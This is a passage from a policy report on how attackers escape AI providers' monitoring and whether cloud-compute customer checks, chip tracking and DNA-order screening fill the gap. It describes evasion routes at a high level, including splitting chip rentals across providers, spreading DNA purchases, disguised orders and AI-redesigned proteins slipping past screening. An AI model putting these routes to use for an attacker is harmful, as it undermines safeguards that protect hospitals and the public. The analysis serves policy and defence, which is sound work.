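Other attackers use monitored and unmonitored models for different parts of a job. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to work out how to automate phishing with DeepSeek. OpenAI reported the same month that hackers mostly made harmless-looking requests and probably used the results for attacks elsewhere.

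Many attackers still go to some trouble to use the best closed models. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that Xanthorox, an underground service for criminals, relied on commercial models. In May, the Google group described attackers who sought anonymous access to the paid versions of leading models through middleware, software that sits between a user and a model. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that the company banned two more groups of accounts, probably from China, in June. The French-speaking activist whom Anthropic caught had used stolen API keys to reach Claude, although he could have downloaded a free model.

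Attackers who use open-weight models can sometimes still be monitored. Google found that the Russian state hacking group APT28 had built malware that requested commands from a model through Hugging Face's online service. A company could have logged those requests, as it could with a closed model.

This is weak evidence of how much misuse has moved outside monitored services. AI providers write many of the reports, and they lose track of attackers who leave their services. Security companies can rarely tell which model an attacker used. Recorded Future recognised CopyCop's models partly from their mistakes, so a group using a model that made fewer mistakes might have escaped notice. Even Hugging Face, which had a detailed record of the intrusion, couldn't tell at first whether the attacker was using a closed or an open-weight model.

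These reports show that some attackers run their own models and that other capable attackers still prefer monitored services, but none of them estimates coverage. Most of the cases date from before GLM-5.3, when attackers lost more capability by leaving the closed models. The number who leave has therefore probably grown, but no published figure shows by how much.

### Individuals, criminal groups and states

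Individuals usually find it hardest to leave the monitored services, because someone with an ordinary computer can't run the largest open-weight models and may not know how to set up a rented server. Providers therefore have a good chance of seeing an unskilled person who wants help with a difficult attack, but much less chance of seeing someone who wants to make fake nude images. More than half of the modified models that Sokhansanj found came in a format designed for consumer hardware.

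Criminal groups can pay for servers, hire people to run them, and sell access to others. Cato Networks (2025) describes Nytheon AI, a service whose operators combined several open models, including one labelled uncensored, behind a single interface. Cato sells security products, so it has a reason to emphasise such threats, but the business model is plausible. One skilled operator can give hundreds of unskilled customers a model that no legitimate provider monitors. The operator is also a weak point, because police who seize its servers might identify all the customers.

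States differ greatly in the AI they can use. China has companies that train leading models, so its security services could have capable models that no foreign company ever sees. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, says China may well have very good models it keeps private. He gives no evidence, though outsiders would be unlikely to find any. A government without such companies can run open-weight models or use foreign services under false names. Reports from Anthropic and OpenAI cover only the state hackers who chose an American service, so they are a poor guide to what the most capable states do with AI.

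The distinction between states and other groups is also unclear in practice. Dougan is a private individual, but a military intelligence agency reportedly paid for his servers. A group that gets models and money from a government may never need a monitored service, even if it could afford little on its own.

### What the United States and China could share

American and Chinese companies develop the vast majority of the leading models, so the two governments together could cover far more misuse than either could alone. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have organised unofficial talks on AI and national security between experts from the two countries. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by participants, makes three proposals about groups that don't work for a government:

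1. Agree on common limits for what models will do in hacking, chemistry and biology, so that criminals can't simply pick the more permissive country's models. Chan calls this "safety arbitrage".
2. Share information about people who try to misuse models, including examples of their requests, their patterns of behaviour and their likely aims.
3. Set up emergency channels so that, if a group disguises an attack to look as though it came from the other country, the two governments can clear this up before they retaliate.

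The second proposal would address a gap in providers' monitoring. If OpenAI bans a group and it moves to a Chinese company's online service, that company could watch for the same behaviour. Chan notes that the US and China have shared information on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs before, though to a limited degree.

Sharing information could endanger critics of the Chinese government. The user in the Takaichi case also described campaigns to silence Chinese dissidents abroad. If the two governments exchanged lists of dangerous users, Chinese police might add critics to theirs or use American information to find them. An agreement limited to a few crimes that both governments want to stop, such as making pathogens or attacking hospitals, would be safer and probably easier to reach. Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese participants, similarly recommends starting with small steps on specific high-risk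 uses.

Other participants doubt that these measures would be enough. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings supports Chan's ideas but expects them to work only if the major powers stop using advanced technologies against one another. Zheng Lefeng points out that criminals could move to whichever country has the weakest rules, and wants the two governments to build a wider agreement through the United Nations. Such an agreement could bring more online services under common rules, but it would do little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

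## Whether watching cloud computing, chips and DNA orders fills the gaps

When people run a downloaded model themselves, its developer can't see what they do with it. But they may have to rent chips from a cloud company or buy them from a dealer, and someone planning a biological attack would probably need to order DNA. These suppliers could notice an attacker regardless of the model used, but only if they see enough to recognise misuse.

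### What a cloud bill shows

Cloud companies charge for AI chips by the hour, so they know how many chip-hours each customer has bought. Multiplying those hours by the chip's speed gives the most operations the customer could have run. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim propose basing customer checks on this number, because a provider can calculate it without opening the customer's files.

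Under their scheme, a customer approaching a set number of operations would have to name its directors and ultimate owners and explain what the computing is for. The provider would check the names against government registries and sanctions lists, and would continue to monitor the customer afterwards. Warning signs include money from an unclear source and an order far larger than today's leading models need. A provider that finds a problem can cut the customer off immediately, whereas a seller can't take back a chip it has shipped.

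Watching cloud computing works well for large training runs. Training a model with 10²⁵ operations would take 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips about 39 days if each ran at 30 percent of its top speed. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $18.5 million. The customer would also have to ask for unusually fast connections, because the chips exchange results constantly during training.

Misuse of a finished model is much harder to detect. AISI's attack on a simulated company network cost about $46 per run with GLM-5.2. At $2 per chip-hour, that buys 23 chip-hours, about 400,000 times less than the training run. Classifying workloads as training or running a model, which Heim and colleagues examine, wouldn't help much because many legitimate companies run finished models all day.

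Even a very large attack could stay below a threshold designed for training. Ten such runs against each of 5,000 hospitals would take 1.15 million chip-hours, or about 1,600 chips for a month. At full speed, those chips would carry out about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half of 10²⁵. A provider would notice a new customer who wanted 1,600 chips, and might ask questions. But the attacker could rent 100 chips from each of 16 providers, because separate copies of a model don't need to exchange results.

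### What banks learned about checking customers

Egan and Heim take the idea from banking, where customer checks have a long and mixed history. US banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers began splitting their transactions into smaller ones. The government eventually made this practice, called structuring, a crime. Cloud companies could look for split orders by comparing their customer records, but US competition law may limit what rivals can share.

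Banks also mostly failed to comply with the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, when regulators didn't enforce them. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022 complying with rules against financial crime. Egan and Heim expect their scheme to cost far less, since only a handful of customers train models as large as GPT-4. That saving depends on ignoring small customers. To catch people misusing finished models, providers would have to check customers who spend only $46, which would bring the cost and intrusion much closer to those of banking. Egan and Heim leave monitoring the compute used to run finished models to later work, and say that other safeguards must deal with dangerous models that take little compute to train.

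### The American rules on cloud computing

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making customer checks compulsory. US cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any transaction by them that could result in a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). The department took comments until the end of April 2024 but does not appear to have finished the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed and not enacted.

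The department's rule on renting advanced chips took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Before shipping to a foreign data centre, a chip seller must now collect evidence of how the data centre screens the companies that rent from it, including who owns them directly or indirectly.

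These checks are thorough, but the rule covers only companies based in Macau or one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. It doesn't apply to a criminal who rents chips through a company in Denmark, however many he rents.

The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States, because a chip that stays in the country is not an export (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). The 2024 proposal would have covered foreign customers of American providers. Without it, a foreign company can avoid the new checks by renting from a data centre in Texas.

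The rule still applies after a chip is sold. If a data centre abroad starts renting too much computing power to a Chinese company two years after the sale, the data centre needs a licence, even if it didn't import the chips. The department also claims that, since 2023, an older rule has covered chips for data centres whose main user is a Chinese company. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past arrangements contestable, and a court may have to settle them.

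### Why a fixed training threshold misses more each year

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations could pose a "systemic risk", so its developer has to notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents. Whether a model crosses this threshold is easy to check and hard to dispute, and developers can estimate it before training starts. But the amount of computing used to train a model doesn't measure what the model can do.

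If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of E each year, then after *t* years a developer can match a model that once needed 10²⁵ operations with

10²⁵ ÷ Eᵗ.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²¹ |

At Epoch AI's rate, training a model as capable as one that was just large enough to be covered takes a hundredth of the compute two years later. About 130 H100 chips could do that in a month, and many universities and small companies could afford that many.

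Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took less than half as many operations as the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so a capable model can already fall below it. The European Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, but someone has to notice the model first.

A fixed threshold also covers more and more ordinary models over time. The largest training runs keep growing, so a run that is exceptional one year can be ordinary two or three years later. Egan and Heim therefore want the government to review the threshold regularly. They would lower it when algorithms improve and might raise it when society gets better at dealing with a danger.

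Regulators would have to decide whether the threshold is for spotting new dangers or tracking known ones, because one number can't do both. If they raise it over time, they keep their attention on the few companies at the frontier, where new dangers tend to appear first. If they lower it, they can keep watching an ability already known to be dangerous, but they have to cover more developers every year, as Toner warned. The frontier seems the better target, because a training threshold can help the government learn of a new capability but can't do much about it once people have copies of the weights.

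### What tracking chips would add

The US government licenses exports of advanced chips but often can't tell where a chip goes afterwards. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to check.

The bill became more urgent in March 2026, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with smuggling Nvidia chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 that month, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That version accepted companies' existing security practices as one way to comply and let the commerce secretary waive some requirements that would harm American competitiveness. It did not require location tracking or a remote off-switch.

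The bill had not become law by early December 2026, but its chances had improved greatly. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the last senator whose approval it needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. If it became law, the department would have to require a way to track the location or monitor the inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.

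In March, the chip industry's American trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman and a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment, but its later actions support his account. At the end of November, Nvidia said it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install software that can track the chips' location for US government audits.

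The department could choose between methods that differ a lot in strength:

- A company could simply attest that its chips are where they should be. This costs almost nothing, and a smuggler would have no trouble lying.
- An inspector could visit and count them.
- Each chip could answer timed signals, as described earlier. This is the strictest method, and it works continuously.

Inspectors don't need to check every chip. Suppose that a data centre should hold 10,000 chips and has secretly sold 500 of them. An inspector who picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips will find at least one missing with a probability of

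1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

The method fails if the owner has time to borrow replacements or forge labels. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the committee's text refers only to "periodic" audits, which could mean visits the owner can predict. Nuclear inspectors rely on surprise. Rehman isn't a lawyer, but the point is sound, and the department could fix the problem when it writes the detailed rules. The text gives the department up to a year to impose the first requirements.

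Location tracking would mostly expose smuggling. If it shows that a chip licensed for Malaysia is in Shenzhen, the government knows which sale to investigate. A chip that stays in Malaysia but runs jobs for a customer in Shenzhen would pass a location check, so the checks are not much use without the cloud rule. Neither the checks nor the rule would show that a customer was using a properly located chip to attack a hospital.

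Ordinary hardware limits what this monitoring can catch. The bill covers advanced chips, mostly those used in data centres, and nobody proposes to track every gaming computer. But models that fit on a consumer graphics card have trailed the frontier by only about a year, so a person who needs just one copy of a model with a given skill can run it on untracked hardware about a year after frontier models gain that skill. Running thousands of copies or training a frontier model will require data-centre chips for much longer.

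### How DNA suppliers check orders

DNA suppliers have screened orders for much longer than anyone has monitored AI. Several of the largest set up the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common procedure. Gammack, writing from a supplier's point of view in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, explains that when an order resembles a known pathogen or toxin, the company investigates the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

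Most customers never notice that DNA suppliers screen their orders. A laboratory with a good reason to study a dangerous virus may have to answer questions and wait. The supplier should refuse the same order from a stranger with no institutional affiliation.

Consortium members have estimated that they account for about 80 percent of the world's capacity. But people planning an attack can look for suppliers that don't screen, so that figure doesn't measure how much misuse screening would catch. Gammack calls the arrangement "largely an honor system". Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so suppliers that skip it can win business from those that screen. This is why he and other suppliers have asked the government to regulate them.

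### Where screening is compulsory

The United States took its largest step towards regulating synthetic DNA on 5 November 2026, when it issued new rules. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen orders, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news article based on a report in the journal *Science*. The same applies to benchtop synthesisers, which let laboratories make their own DNA. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, so the last should apply by October 2027.

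A private company or an individual without federal money can still use a supplier that doesn't screen. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in January 2026 that would close this gap. It would direct the commerce secretary to make all gene-synthesis companies screen both orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). NTI argues that Congress already has the text it needs and only has to pass it.

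The policy could still affect people it doesn't bind. A supplier that wants to sell to federally funded laboratories has to build a screening system anyway, and may find it simpler to screen everyone. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), hopes suppliers will do this. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects a similar effect abroad, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market. The incentive to screen is strong for a large supplier but weak for one whose customers choose it because it doesn't screen them.

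British government guidance published in October 2024 asks suppliers to screen orders but doesn't require it. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, but the European Parliament and member states must approve the act before the rules can take effect. New Zealand is also working on rules, according to Hopkins.

### How well screening works

In 2024, Esvelt's group reported the best-known test of DNA screening. It had placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped the DNA. The result shows that membership of a voluntary scheme, or a written screening policy, is poor evidence that a supplier can catch someone who is trying to evade screening. The test used only one virus and customers who knew the system's weaknesses, so it is weak evidence of how often suppliers would stop a clumsy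 amateur.

AI can also weaken screening by redesigning a harmful protein so that its sequence no longer closely resembles anything on a list. Encouragingly, a team led by Microsoft researchers told the makers of screening software about this weakness and worked with them on a fix before publishing in 2025. The updated programs caught about 97 percent of the redesigned sequences most likely to work. But the fix depended on suppliers installing the update, and software makers will have to repeat the work as design tools improve.

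The official American standard is changing in the same way. Ram wrote on 2 October 2026 that from 13 October it would be based on what a sequence does rather than what it resembles. That is the right test, but it is much harder to apply, because scientists often can't predict the function of an unfamiliar sequence. The government had promised guidance before the change but had not yet issued it.

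Experts quoted by 王 see other gaps in the November policy. It exempts very short sequences, and Esvelt worries that this lets people spread their purchases among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that scientists can alter a pathogen without ordering synthetic DNA. The policy also applies only to new benchtop machines. It encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back or replace those already in laboratories.

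Money may be the most immediate problem. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has to carry out the policy, but the government hasn't given it enough funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but says that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. The bank rules of the 1970s achieved little while nobody enforced them, and the same could happen here.

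### How the three compare

The most important difference is how close each kind of monitoring gets to the harm. A DNA company can read the dangerous sequence itself, whereas a cloud company mostly sees how much computing a customer uses, and chip tracking shows only where a chip is.

| | Cloud checks | Chip location checks | DNA screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage in late 2026 | Foreign data centres that rent to companies from China and other embargoed countries | Foreign companies that rent out Nvidia chips, under Nvidia's own policy | Suppliers that screen voluntarily; soon all purchases by federally funded US researchers |
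| Main cost | Identity checks on large customers | Tracking software and inspections | Expert review of suspicious orders, and delays |
| Privacy | The provider doesn't have to read customers' data | Location only | The supplier reads the sequence, which may be a trade secret |
| What weakens it | Cheaper training, and models that need few chips to run | Consumer hardware that can run capable models | Benchtop machines, and other ways to alter DNA |

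The table also shows a trade-off between privacy and usefulness. Cloud checks are cheap and protect customers' privacy because the provider looks only at totals, but it can't tell an attack from ordinary work using totals alone. A provider that inspected what its customers were running would catch more misuse but would lose the hospitals and drug companies that chose a rented server to keep their data private.

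The cloud and chip checks weaken fastest as AI gets cheaper to develop. If training a given ability takes ten times less compute each year, a check for its development has to look for customers a tenth the size each year. Progress in AI doesn't directly make DNA easier to obtain, so DNA screening could remain useful long after a dangerous model can run on ordinary laptops. Screening will weaken as benchtop machines that make DNA get cheaper and more common. Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of how fast that will happen. A rule that covers the machines is much easier to introduce while few laboratories own one.

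Monitoring cloud computing, chips and DNA orders does little about fraud, fake images or small cyberattacks, which need neither many chips nor any DNA. Cloud and chip checks are most useful for finding out who is training a large model or suddenly running many copies of one. If someone plans a biological attack with a downloaded model, DNA screening may be the only remaining check outside the laboratory.

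Two weak checks can together be quite strong if different people get past each. Suppose that AI companies' monitoring stops 60 percent of would-be biological attackers and DNA screening stops 60 percent of those who reach it. If the two are independent, the share that gets past both is

0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent.

The two checks probably aren't independent. Someone skilled enough to run a large model on their own servers is also more likely to know which DNA suppliers don't screen. If exactly the same people can evade both checks, the second adds nothing and 40 percent still get through. DNA screening therefore adds most when even technically skilled people find it hard to evade, which requires covering every supplier and testing them with disguised orders.
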